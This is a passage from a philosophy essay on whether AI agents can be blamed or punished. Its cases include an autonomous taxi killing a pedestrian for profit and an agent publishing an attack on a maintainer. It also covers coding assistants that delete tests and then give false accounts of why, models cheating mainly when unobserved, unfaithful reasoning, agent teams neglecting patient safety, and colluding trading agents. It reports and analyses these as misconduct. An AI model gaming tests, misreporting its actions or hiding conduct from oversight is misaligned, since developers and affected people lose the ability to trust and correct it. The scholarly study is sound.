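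The thermometer is also a poor comparison for a system that acts. Tesber uses its representation of the road to steer, and corrects that representation when its cameras show something new, even if no person ever looks at it. A teleofunctionalist would say the representation is about the road because it plays this role.

Current models learn by predicting existing text and also by reinforcement learning, in which a model samples its own attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. Keshet writes that sampling is not used in training, but this is true only of the text-prediction stage. Through reinforcement learning, models learn to complete tasks as well as to continue text. This doesn't show that they make commitments, but it weakens an argument that starts from how they learn.

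Keshet's point about commitment is stronger. In one conversation a model may produce a statement that people ought to keep their promises, and in another a justification for breaking one. Keshet says it has no capacity to reconcile the two. A current model can usually try if someone shows it both answers, but otherwise nothing prompts it to. This is a good reason to doubt a model's promises but a weaker reason to deny attributability, because an agent's conduct can show contempt without any commitment to being contemptuous. In McKenna's example, Leslie's remark about Hispanics could show contempt even if she never noticed what it revealed about her.

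### Standing that only people can give

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, thinks that what happens inside a model is secondary. Fenoglio follows the philosopher Robert Brandom, who describes conversation as a practice in which people keep score of each other's commitments and entitlements. If a colleague tells you that a meeting is at three, she commits herself to that claim, and you are entitled to rely on it and to challenge her if the room is empty. If a chatbot gives you the time and you pass it on, your colleagues will hold you to it. Only people correct the claim and answer for it. On this view, people confer a place in the practice, so no test of a model's abilities could show that it has one.

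This faces the same difficulty as Watson's reading of Strawson, on which whether people are responsible depends on the practice of holding them responsible. Enslaved people were capable of testifying even in societies that refused to accept their testimony. If a practice can be mistaken about who has standing, something about the excluded people must explain the mistake, and their capacities are the obvious candidate. If it can't be, machines will have standing as soon as enough people treat them as having it, as some of Shambaugh's readers already treated MJ Rathbun.

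Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial agents a place in the practice. One obstacle is that making a commitment normally puts something at risk. A colleague who is often wrong about meetings loses people's trust and minds losing it, but it is unclear what a chatbot loses.

### Does it have to feel?

Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that an agent that can't feel pleasure or pain can't be morally responsible. She imagines a "moral zombie", which behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. If it steps on your foot and you tell it that this hurts, it moves. Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason you gave, because it has never felt pain and doesn't know what is bad about it. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour by extrapolating from other kinds of pain, but a being that has never felt anything has nothing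 to extrapolate from. Véliz thinks that algorithms are in this position, and that the burden of proof is on anyone who says they can feel.

A functionalist would reply that responding appropriately to moral reasons and to criticism is enough. Véliz doubts that machines will ever manage even this, because they follow substitutes for moral reasons. A program instructed not to make people cry would rule out vaccinating children until someone added an exception, and it would fail again at the next unforeseen case. She also writes that people can program an algorithm but can't persuade it with good reasons. One of her examples is an algorithm that finds vulnerable customers for low-quality colleges and can't consider whether it should do so.

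These descriptions fitted many systems in 2021 but do not fit current language models. A model needs no special rule to judge that a vaccination is justified even if it causes some tears. It may object if someone asks it to pick out people with money troubles as customers for a worthless degree, but agree to help if told that the list is for a charity that gives free debt advice. It could do all this without feeling anything, so these examples do not refute Véliz's main argument, but such behaviour no longer separates people from machines as clearly as she supposed.

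The main argument is more convincing for some wrongs than for others. An agent that has never suffered may well miss what is bad about cruelty, as did the rapist Levy quotes, who didn't find fear unpleasant. It is less clear what such an agent would miss about fabricating experimental results. To see why that is wrong, it would need to understand that other people are relying on the results and have a claim to the truth. Véliz could answer that this matters only because those people can suffer or be let down. That would explain why the victims of a wrong must have feelings, but it doesn't follow that the wrongdoer must have them too.

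Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, an Oxford thesis that Véliz co-supervised, argues that moral agency doesn't require consciousness, but that existing AI systems still aren't moral agents. On one view Semler considers, a system has mental states if attributing them to it is the best way to make sense of its behaviour. On the other, it must have the right internal representations. Semler argues that language models and reinforcement learning systems meet neither condition. If that is right, Tesber has no desires and the taxi argument fails at its second step. Semler also finds that AI systems have only minimal moral competence.

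Semler submitted the thesis in January 2025, and newer systems have since overtaken the ones it covers. Its conclusion could be false of a better system, whereas Véliz's main argument applies to any machine that feels nothing, however capable. Semler also distinguishes agents whose actions can be morally wrong from agents who are responsible for their actions. A taxi might belong only to the first group, in which case it would have acted wrongly in driving over the man but would not be blameworthy.

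### Goals that someone else installed

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) that a robot's history would prevent it from being responsible even if it had every capacity a moral agent needs. They draw on Alfred Mele's view that an agent's autonomy depends partly on how it acquired its values. Engineers give a robot its goals and the robot can't shed them, so Hakli and Mäkelä compare it to a manipulated person.

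Altehenger and colleagues answer that how an agent came to be the way it is may affect what it deserves, but not what it is like. Suppose neuroscientists secretly made Travis ruthless. It may then be unfair to make him suffer for what he did, but he is still ruthless and his act still shows it. This is convincing, because calling someone ruthless describes what he is like, not how he became that way. The objection still applies to the claim that a machine could deserve to suffer, just as Plum's case counts against the claim that he deserves to.

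The comparison with manipulation is also imperfect. In Fischer's example, the implanted value interferes with a man who already had values. A new robot has no earlier values for its engineers to override, so it is more like a child, who gets her first values from her genes and upbringing. List observes that parents help shape their children but normally aren't responsible for what those children do as adults. Hakli and Mäkelä could reply that children can later revise what their parents taught them.

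Their picture of engineers installing goals fits some systems better than others. If Tesber's owner had typed in an order to drive over anyone in the way, we would blame the owner, and the same goes for some of MJ Rathbun's instructions in SOUL.md. But training can also produce behaviour that developers tried to prevent. When a model learns to cheat on its tasks, neither the model nor anyone else chose that tendency, but the model isn't carrying out a manipulator's purposes.

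### Answers and apologies

Someone who reproaches an agent seeks an answer from it, but an agent can be ruthless without being able to answer for it. Tigard (2021), in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, proposes that engineers design some machines to recognise when people demand answers and to provide them. In one of his examples, a robot dims an elderly woman's lights and, when she asks why, tells her that she sleeps better when night-time settings begin at 19:00. In another, a music app admits that it recommended a record because the label paid for the promotion.

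Altehenger and colleagues cite Tigard as arguing that AI systems can be blameworthy in the answerability sense, but he makes a more modest claim in this paper. He doubts that machines can have reasons as people do, and proposes a useful imitation of human answerability, because people find it unsettling not to know why things happen to them. The imitation is useful only if the answers are true. If a music app explained a recommendation by saying "you like similar bands" when the label had paid for it, the listener might be satisfied with the answer, but she would be misled.

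Tigard had to imagine such machines, but current models give most of the outward signs of uptake. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a fault, and it deletes the test that reveals the fault. When she tells it that this was dishonest, it will typically admit what it did, explain why it was wrong, apologise, restore the test and look for the real fault. Current models can also produce new sentences when they need them, unlike Sandra, who spoke a language without fully understanding it.

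The case of the dog-sitter on medication suggested that uptake depends more on acknowledging the wrong than on feeling guilty. An assistant that acknowledges a wrong should be able to tell a fair accusation from an unfair one. If it apologises just as readily when it is falsely accused of deleting a test, it is only placating the programmer. Its account of what it did should also be true. If it deleted the test because that was the quickest way to a passing result, but says that it misread the instructions, it has acknowledged a different fault from the one it committed.

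Research from 2025 gives reason to distrust models' explanations of their own answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning it wrote before answering mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages may no longer hold, but the study shows that a fluent explanation can omit something that changed the answer.

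Other studies, which Fenoglio reviews, suggest that models have some knowledge of themselves. Models trained to behave in a particular way could describe this tendency when asked. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's internal activity and tested whether the model's reports about itself reflected it. He found that models have a limited ability to do this, which is highly unreliable and varies with the context. Fenoglio argues that even accurate self-reports would be effects of a model's internal states, not commitments that it answers for. Either way, the unreliability matters, because someone who reproaches an agent is partly asking for a true account of why it acted.

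People also give false accounts of their reasons, and others check those accounts against their later behaviour. The dog-sitter never again agreed to a job that he wouldn't do. The coding assistant may begin its next conversation with no record of the reproach and delete another test. If it keeps notes, it may do better, but MJ Rathbun kept notes and apologised, and its article stayed online. Current models therefore show something like uptake within a conversation, but its sincerity is doubtful and there is little assurance that it will last. It is also unclear whether another copy of the model, which never received the reproach, is the same agent, and this matters more for punishment.

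### Cheating rates and character

Testers can also judge a model by how it behaves over many runs instead of by what it says about itself. Suppose they give two models from the same developer the same set of tasks that each have a forbidden shortcut. One model cheats in 1% of runs and the other in 60%.

One model cheats sixty times as often as the other, and neither the tasks nor the developer can explain the difference, because both models had the same tasks and were made by the same company. Sampling may determine which run goes wrong, but it doesn't explain why the rates differ so much. It would therefore be reasonable to attribute a tendency to cheat to the model that cheats more, much as one would to an employee who pads most of his expense claims.

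A tendency to cheat does not by itself show a quality of will, since cheap glasses also tend to break more often than toughened ones. A model might cheat because it doesn't realise that a shortcut is forbidden, which is closer to an excuse. It might be unable to do the task honestly and treat any passing result as success. Or it might recognise the rule and give it no weight, as Travis did. A low rate of cheating is also ambiguous, because a model might behave well only when it detects a test.

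Comparing one model's behaviour under different conditions would be more informative than comparing different models. Testers could state the rule more clearly, make the honest method easier or remove every sign that anyone is checking. If the second model stopped cheating once the rule was clear, its earlier cheating would look like a misunderstanding. If it knew the rule and cheated mainly when nobody seemed to be checking, its behaviour would resemble Travis's in the lane.

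## What blaming an artificial agent achieves and whom it lets off

There might be no point in blaming an artificial agent, even one as ruthless as Travis. Blame might also do some good when directed at an agent that isn't blameworthy. Altehenger and Menges ask only whether blame has a point. They consider six things blame can do and whether it could still do them if the target were an AI system with at least simple beliefs and goals.

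### Six uses of blame

Altehenger and Menges give up only one use of blame for current AI systems, which is retribution. Blame can give a wrongdoer what he deserves only if it harms him. They think something is harmful only if it causes pain, frustrates a desire, sets back an interest or makes a life go worse. They doubt that current AI systems feel anything, and they see no reason to assume that such systems want to avoid blame. They don't regret giving up retribution, because they deny that a guilty party's suffering is good in itself.

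Blame can still change behaviour if the system recognises blame and learns from it, or if a supervisor adjusts it after complaints. Altehenger and Menges think that machines might even respond better than people, who often blame someone else or lack the willpower to change. This seems too optimistic. A coding assistant that learns from complaints may stop admitting mistakes if users complain whenever it admits one. And a released language model usually doesn't learn from a rebuke.

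A third use of blame is to start a conversation about what was wrong. Altehenger and Menges wrote that the systems of the time could not explain or justify their decisions. Current models can discuss their conduct at length, although their explanations may be false. But Altehenger and Menges argue that the target need not take part in the conversation. Germans discuss the crimes of the Nazis, and Americans discuss the crimes of slaveholders, to improve their own moral understanding. For the same reason, people could discuss a self-driving car that puts a quick journey ahead of pedestrians' safety. This is right, but they could have that discussion without blaming the car. Crash investigators can conclude that its priorities were unacceptable and leave open whether a car can be blamed at all.

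Protest against a self-driving car makes most sense if the car can weigh people's safety and gives it too little weight, which is close to what would make the car blameworthy. A pedestrian who shouts at the car after a near miss insists that her safety matters, and bystanders can agree with her even if the car has no microphone. But on protest theories, she is rejecting something that the car's conduct implies about her. If the company set the car to put speed first, this is the company's view of her, and she has more reason to shout at the company. If the car learned this priority by itself, there may be no view to reject unless the car has one.

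Signalling through blame carries over to artificial agents more easily than blame's other uses, because the signal is about the blamer. Altehenger and Menges imagine a robot waiter that serves white customers first. A diner who tells it off shows the customers it ignored that she is on their side, whether or not the robot understands. But she risks little, since the robot is unlikely to retaliate, and she would show more commitment by complaining to the owner or leaving without her meal.

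Finally, blame helps people manage their relationships. In another of Altehenger and Menges's examples, an AI system replaces a butler and plans the work of the household's staff. It does this well for a long time, then starts to prioritize searching for online bargains. Its faulty plans lead to quarrels and unnecessary dismissals, so its users stop relying on it and order a new one. This is sensible, but as with the jammed drill, it is blame only if they think the system showed too little regard for someone's claims, and not if they are simply replacing a faulty product to get better plans.

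### From useful to a reason

Altehenger and Menges conclude that people have a pro tanto reason to extend blame to AI systems, meaning a reason that other considerations can outweigh. They rely on the principle that there is some reason to extend blame to a new kind of target if blame would keep enough of its valuable functions with that target. They use "valuable function" to mean just a good effect.

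The principle seems to justify too much. When a flood ruins a village, a farmer might curse the river in front of his neighbours, which could show that he cares about their losses and start a discussion about flood defences. Yet these benefits hardly give anyone a reason to extend the practice of blame to rivers. Altehenger and Menges would reply that they are discussing agents, and a river has no beliefs or goals. But the effects on the neighbours don't depend on whether the river has goals, so something other than these effects must explain why agency matters.

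They could accept that there is a very weak reason to blame the river, but then the conclusion about AI systems may be just as weak. Its strength also depends on what else people could do. If a complaint to the car's manufacturer would register the pedestrian's protest, show her neighbours where she stands and perhaps get the car's priorities changed, blaming the car as well adds little.

Good effects are also the wrong kind of reason to resent a person or a machine. A patient may have reason to tell a medical chatbot that its advice was reckless so that other patients will hear her, but she has reason to resent the chatbot only if it has done something that merits resentment.

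### Blame that cannot hurt

Altehenger and Menges think there may be good reason to blame AI systems even if they are never blameworthy. Blaming a person who isn't blameworthy is usually unfair because blame hurts, and they have argued that it doesn't hurt machines. This fits Wallace's argument that the unfairness comes from exposing someone to something like a sanction.

But blame can be mistaken even when it isn't unfair. Suppose people have long blamed a dead engineer for the collapse of a bridge, and new evidence shows that his design was sound. Even someone who thinks the dead can't be harmed should stop blaming him, because he wasn't at fault. Similarly, if someone resents a chatbot for showing contempt and the chatbot is incapable of contempt, the resentment is mistaken even if it hurts nobody. Altehenger and Menges partly allow for this, since they say blame is fully appropriate only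 if it is also fitting and deserved.

The claim that blame can't hurt machines is also weaker than it looks. Altehenger and Menges argue, in work with Schulte, that Tesber desires profit. If passengers blame Tesber by refusing to ride in it, Tesber earns less, which frustrates that desire. Altehenger and Menges could answer that a frustrated desire harms only beings whose lives can go well or badly. That is plausible, but then their argument requires that AI systems have no welfare, not just that they have no particular wish to avoid blame.

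Blaming a machine can also be unfair to people. If passengers blame Tesber, its owner may avoid questions about why it was on the road, and the dead man's family may never get an answer.

### Naming who is responsible

Methods other than blame can also make an AI system attend to what matters. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that share a job. In one task, agents had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

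The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for programs built by a single agent. With two less capable models, the gap was 5 points or less.

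Psychologists use the term diffusion of responsibility for the tendency of people in groups to leave a problem to someone else. The agents behaved similarly. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real patient records, and so less likely to discover that it was missing cases. When an agent in a team did discover this, it was less likely to try to fix the problem, and sometimes said that fixing it was another agent's job. Across all five models, the average gap was 24 points. It shrank to 4 points once the researchers adjusted for whether anyone in the team had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. They had not assigned these behaviours at random, so this suggests but doesn't prove that differences in these behaviours caused the gap.

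Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap. Naming one of them safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 points over the ordinary team, and by 32 points when the project manager also wrote a safety requirements document. In a second task, in which agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, naming a lead alone made almost no difference, and adding the document produced a gain of about 9 points. Diffusion of responsibility also explained much less of the gap in that task.

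Nobody had to blame an agent to get these improvements. The safety lead was responsible in the way a nurse is responsible for a drug trolley, with a job to do and the authority to do it. This doesn't establish that the lead is a fit target of blame if it fails. Srinivasan and colleagues also note that keeping to an assigned task can be sensible, since an agent that goes beyond its instructions may cause other harm. An agent that did only what the project manager asked may therefore have something like an excuse, while a person who sets up such a team for a hospital and puts nobody in charge of safety has a weaker one.

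### The responsibility gap

In some cases, however, it is harder to find a person at fault. Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in a 2004 article on machines that learn. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they assume that one of them could predict and control what it would do. Matthias argued that this assumption fails for a machine that learns from its surroundings and acts on rules that nobody wrote. It would be unfair to blame people for what they could not foresee or prevent, and he did not think the machine could be blamed instead.

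One reply is that developers don't have to foresee a particular harm to be at fault. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but she knows enough to keep it on a lead. If a company releases an agent without testing whether it attacks people who refuse its requests, the company can't excuse itself by saying it didn't expect this particular attack. Deployers also choose which jobs to give an agent and how closely to supervise it, and users choose what to ask of it. Each may be to blame for their own carelessness even if the agent's decision surprised them all.

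Another reply draws on employment law. Employers generally have to pay for harm their employees negligently cause at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a Pennsylvania case in which the jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court treated the employer as responsible for the full 64%. Courts could treat an AI system's share of the fault in the same way, or they could treat the system as a defective product, whose maker has to pay even without proof of carelessness. European Union rules take the second approach for AI products released from 9 December 2026.

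These rules ensure that someone compensates the victim, but they don't make that person blameworthy. Suppose a developer tests an agent thoroughly, a hospital supervises it well and a doctor gives it a reasonable instruction, yet it does something terrible that none of them had reason to expect. The developer may have to pay, but nobody need think worse of the developer, as with a library fine. If everyone took proper care, there may be no person to blame. That conclusion is uncomfortable when the harm looks like someone's decision, but people already accept it when a carefully maintained bridge collapses in an unforeseeable earthquake.

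### Who gets let off

Altehenger and Menges accept that blaming a machine may draw attention away from a guilty designer or company. This is Wasserziehr's main objection in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*. He argues that AI systems are tools built by people with clear interests, and that the more human these tools seem, the more easily their makers can avoid responsibility.

Organisations have already tried to shift blame onto algorithms and chatbots. In 2020, Stanford Medical Center gave only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians a place in the first round of Covid-19 vaccinations, although many residents were treating Covid patients. Some administrators and staff working from home did get places. The hospital's leaders apologised and blamed a "very complex" algorithm, and protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks". Air Canada tried to distance itself from wrong information that its chatbot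 had given a customer. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reports that the ruling held the airline as responsible for the chatbot's answers as for the rest of its website.

Altehenger and Menges give three replies to the worry that blaming a machine deflects blame from the people responsible. First, this risk can outweigh the reason to blame the machine, so they can agree that people should sometimes blame only the company. Second, if there is a responsibility gap, no person is guilty, so blaming the machine doesn't protect anyone who is. Third, people sometimes need to respond at once, and the machine may be the only target within reach, as when a robot waiter ignores a customer and its designers are miles away.

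The first reply is fair. The second is harder to apply, because people rarely know at the start whether anyone was at fault. If they blame the machine straight away, they may never look for the manager who cancelled the safety tests. The third reply shows that someone should speak up, but a diner can tell the ignored customer that this is a disgraceful way to treat him without accusing the robot. That gives him the same support and leaves the question of blame open.

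Keeping blame away from a machine does not guarantee that it will reach the right people. Madeleine Elish uses "moral crumple zone" to describe cases in which the nearest human operator is blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. She compares the operator, who absorbs blame that might otherwise reach the technology and the company behind it, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Suppose a night nurse has to approve 200 automated prescriptions in an hour and misses a wrong dose. The hospital may discipline her because she pressed the button, even though the people who designed the job made careful checking impossible.

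### Reproaching one's own product

A developer may lack the standing to reproach an agent it made. People can lose standing to blame through complicity, and a developer may have contributed a great deal to what its agent did. If a developer rewarded a coding assistant for passing tests and never checked how it passed them, the developer is in a poor position to complain that the assistant cheated.

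Making an agent does not by itself remove a developer's standing to blame it. Parents help form their children's characters but can still reproach them for lying, unless the parents taught them to lie or constantly lie themselves. A developer that took reasonable steps to train its agent to be honest is more like an ordinary parent. A careless developer might recover some standing by first admitting its own part in the agent's dishonesty.

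It also matters who hears the reproach. When an engineer tells an agent that it shouldn't have deleted a test, she may be trying to correct it, which she can do whether or not she has standing to blame it. A company that tells customers its agent behaved disgracefully is presenting itself as another injured party. Customers can reasonably object to this even if the criticism is accurate.

### What California's law rules out

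The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), passed in October 2025, bars one way of shifting blame onto an AI system. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

The rule stops developers from pleading "the agent did it, not us", but it doesn't make them liable for everything their systems do. Defendants can still use any other defence, including evidence that their conduct didn't cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. Unforeseeability is the defence that matters for Matthias's argument. A developer sued over an agent's surprising decision can say it had no reason to expect that decision, so the law leaves room for cases in which an AI system does harm and no person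 is legally at fault.

The law stops a company from defending itself by blaming its machine, but the company can still present evidence that another person or entity was partly at fault, such as the user, the worker who approved the machine's decision or the victim. Sometimes this will be right, since a user who orders an agent to break into a bank is plainly at fault. But the law offers no special protection to a worker in a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

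### Does blaming the machine spare people?

Experimental results are mixed, partly because researchers measured blame in different ways. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies, with 628 participants in total, that used cases from driving, medicine and war in which people and machines acted autonomously. In the first two studies, participants blamed agents that broke a norm more than agents that followed one, by about the same margin for people and machines. In the third, blame for either the person or the machine lowered blame for the other.

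This supports part of the deflection objection, since a machine's fault can reduce blame of a person, though the reverse also happens. Reducing a person's blame is sometimes justified, as when the machine broke the rule and the person did everything right.

Joo, in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that whether blaming an AI reduces blame for others can depend on how researchers ask the question. In one experiment, 163 participants read about AI systems that had done wrong, such as one that gave people of high social status priority for vaccines. Some also read that the system was called Tay, a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking and had a dog, and they blamed the AI about two-thirds of a point more on a seven-point scale than the other participants did. Participants rated each party separately, so they could blame the AI more without blaming anyone else less, and the two groups' blame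 of the programmers, the company and the government did not differ significantly.

In another of Joo's experiments, 101 participants had to divide 100% of the responsibility among an AI system that showed violent videos to a small child and the people behind it. Making the AI seem more human raised its share and lowered the company's. This is weaker evidence of deflection, because any increase in the AI's share had to reduce someone else's. Both effects were also small and barely passed a lenient statistical test. Even when the AI seemed more human, the company received a larger share than the AI did.

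In Carro and Lagnado's *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants rated blame for a user and an AI system on separate scales from 0 to 100. When the user told the system to make money by hacking bank accounts, the average rating was 87 for the user and 47 for the system. When the user only asked it to make money and the system chose hacking by itself, the averages were 50 for the user and 74 for the system. The user's lower rating in the second case isn't evidence that blame was deflected onto the system, because the user did something much less bad.

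Two later experiments in the same series varied who else was involved. One added a developer who had carelessly released the system. Participants then judged the user less harshly, especially when the user hadn't asked for the hacking, but their judgements of the AI hardly changed. The other described the AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. Average blame of the user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28. These figures come from different studies with separate participants, so the comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment. Still, it suggests that a more complicated description of the machine can reduce blame of the user, even when participants rate everyone separately.

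Following an AI's advice may excuse selfish behavior less than following a person's. *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants judged people who had acted selfishly after taking advice. Participants saw those who had followed an AI system's advice as more responsible than those who had followed a person's, but punished both about equally.

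### Taking the machine off the list

Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each, drawn from a set of four. The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, its user and the system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide it again among the other three.

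About 36% of the participants assigned the AI system some fault in at least one case. One of them assigned 65% to a system that had deleted business data, and wrote that they "wouldn't put separate blame on" the company. Three others initially divided the fault the same way in a case about an editor who used an AI system on a confidential manuscript, which then leaked. They responded differently when they could no longer assign fault to the AI system.

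| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror, afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror, afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third juror, afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror moved all of the AI system's fault to the company. The second increased everyone's share in proportion. The third gave the company less than before and more than doubled the victim's share. Nguyen and colleagues say that blame "leaks" when the victim or user takes on fault that had belonged to the AI system. Of the 97 judgements in which a participant had at first given the system some fault, blame leaked in 73% when measured against the first juror's answer and in 27% when measured against the second's.

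The larger figure is based on the assumption that the company should take on all of the AI system's fault. The researchers use this assumption as a benchmark without committing to it. The smaller figure is better evidence that people moved blame towards victims and users in particular. But no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI system included both times, so some of the changes may just come from people reconsidering their answers.

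The results still matter for laws like California's. Jurors who can't blame the machine may blame the victim, who then receives less compensation. Nguyen and colleagues propose letting a victim collect the full amount she is owed from any careless deployer or user, so that she doesn't lose out when the user has no money. They acknowledge that this wouldn't help when the blame shifts only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 judgements.

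### What victims want

If the law holds only people and companies to account, some victims may feel that the real culprit has escaped. Ungless and colleagues call this possible mismatch between legal punishment and what the public expects a "satisfaction gap". They argue from earlier work, not new data, that people who want an AI system punished can't simply choose to be satisfied with the punishment of its developer.

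Punishing a machine may not satisfy people's sense of justice. In a series of experiments reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, Eng and Yam (2026) found that people judged machines capable of wrongdoing and punished them for it, but generally felt that justice had been done to a lesser degree than when they punished a person. People's willingness to blame or punish a machine may also depend on the setting. Lee, Ruijten, Frank and colleagues (2021) found that some people who watched a robot online were willing to punish it, whereas participants in a laboratory did not want to blame or punish it.

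## Punishing and deterring artificial agents

Punishing a machine may give people less of a sense of justice than punishing a person, because the machine doesn't suffer. Robert Sparrow used a similar idea to argue against autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007).

### A culprit that cannot suffer

Sparrow imagines an armed aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow doubts that anyone can fairly be held responsible for the machine's act. The programmers may have taken every reasonable care and warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong people, and the officer who sent it did not choose the target.

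The last candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow grants that it might have desires, which people could frustrate by confining or destroying it. But he thinks punishment requires suffering of a kind that would trouble us deeply if the victim turned out to be innocent. Scrapping an innocent aircraft would waste money, but it would not be a serious wrong like imprisoning an innocent pilot. If engineers did build a machine that could suffer in this way, sending it to war in place of a soldier would still endanger someone who matters morally. Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons is unjust, because we owe it even to our enemies that someone accepts responsibility for killing them.

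Zac Cogley's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* (The Gradient) discusses two replies to this conclusion. Stephen Kershnar points out that a woman about to die of natural causes may still use force to defend other people, although nobody can hold her to account afterwards for her mistakes. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that an army may use autonomous weapons if they endanger civilians less than human soldiers would and engineers have made the risk as low as they can. Cogley finds both replies inadequate. He argues that if an army trains its soldiers better than ever and one of them still commits a war crime, the training doesn't settle whether she deserves punishment. He is right, but it doesn't follow that an army should choose a method that kills more civilians so that someone will deserve punishment.

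In 2016, John Danaher raised a related worry about what he called the retribution gap. People want to punish wrongdoers who deserve it, and he predicted that robots wouldn't seem to deserve it. Frustrated people might then turn on programmers or manufacturers who had done nothing wrong. Cogley doubts the prediction and cites an experiment in which a robot called Robovie judged a game. Participants had to find seven objects. They all found more, but Robovie insisted that they had found only five. Afterwards, 65% held the robot accountable to some degree, while none would have held a vending machine accountable. But being annoyed with a robot is different from being satisfied by its punishment. Eng and Yam's experiments address Danaher's question more directly, and they suggest that the gap exists but is only partial.

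### Punishment without pain

Cogley's own reply to Sparrow is that a robot could be a proper subject of punishment without being able to suffer. Robots that work among people will sometimes make mistakes, so engineers will want them to learn from criticism. He proposes a state called machine guilt, which represents that an act was wrong and how serious the wrong was, and makes the robot revise its assessment of such acts. The robot need not feel anything. In people, the pain of guilt may be necessary for learning the lesson, but Cogley thinks it would be better if a robot could learn it without pain.

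Cogley concedes that punishment, by definition, harms the person punished, so he uses "punishment*" to mean destroying or disabling a robot in a way that expresses condemnation. He argues that punishment* could teach, deter and restore trust as human punishment does. If someone objects that the robot isn't hurt, he asks why the hurt mattered. If it mattered only because people enjoy hurting wrongdoers, he thinks we should question how we punish people too.

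A retributivist would answer that the hurt matters because the wrongdoer deserves it, and Cogley's argument gives retributivists little reason to change their minds. Cogley himself also notices a practical difficulty. Engineers could build robots that correct themselves as soon as someone tells them what they did wrong. Disabling such a robot would teach it nothing more, and destroying it would waste what it had learned. Other robots could receive the same correction as a software update.

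Punishment* might still show the dead soldiers' families that the army takes their deaths seriously. But scrapping an aircraft shows this mainly because the aircraft is expensive. The army could bear a similar cost, and convey the same message more directly, by compensating the families and admitting fault.

### What each aim requires

Sparrow's argument concerns only one of the aims that people have in imposing sanctions. The others ask for different things from their target.

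| Aim | How the sanction serves it | What the target needs |
|---|---|---|
| Retribution | It makes a wrongdoer undergo the harm it deserves | The capacity to suffer, as well as responsibility for the wrong |
| Deterrence | The threat of it makes wrongdoing a bad bargain | Goals that the sanction can set back, and the ability to foresee this |
| Incapacitation | It removes the means of doing further harm | Access that someone else controls |
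| Compensation | It pays the victim | Assets that a court can reach |

Incapacitation is the easiest to achieve. A ban from Matplotlib would keep MJ Rathbun's account out of the project even if the agent had no preference about being banned. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a graded version for AI agents that conspire to fix prices. A trading platform could take away an agent's tools or its means of communicating with other agents, restrict it to low-value deals, suspend it for a time and finally bar it permanently.

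Deterrence requires more, but still not a fit target of blame. A taxi like Tesber, whose only goal is profit, would slow down near speed cameras if fines reduced its profit, even if it didn't understand what is wrong with speeding. Only retribution depends on suffering and desert. People who think that nobody deserves to suffer, as Pereboom does, already reject retribution, so they have no reason to mind if it can't be applied to machines.

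### When a threat is large enough

According to Idowu and colleagues, a sanction should leave an agent worse off for breaking a rule than for keeping it. Suppose an agent gains 100 units of progress towards its goals from each breach, and the authorities catch one breach in five. A loss of 500 each time they catch it averages 100 per breach, which exactly cancels the gain, so only a loss above 500 deters it. If the authorities also take back the gain, that makes up 100 of the loss, and the additional penalty must exceed 400. If they catch only one breach in twenty, the total loss must exceed 2,000.

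The agent must also own enough to pay a fine that would deter it. A fine of 600 would be large enough, but a court can take only 300 from an agent that owns 300. The breach then costs the agent 60 on average, leaving it with an average net gain of 40.

Copying changes the calculation more. Suppose the sanction is to delete the copy that broke the rule. If that copy would have contributed another 600 to its goals and nothing else could do its work, deleting it sets those goals back as much as a fine of 600. But if someone can start an identical copy at no cost, the work continues and the deletion doesn't set the goals back at all.

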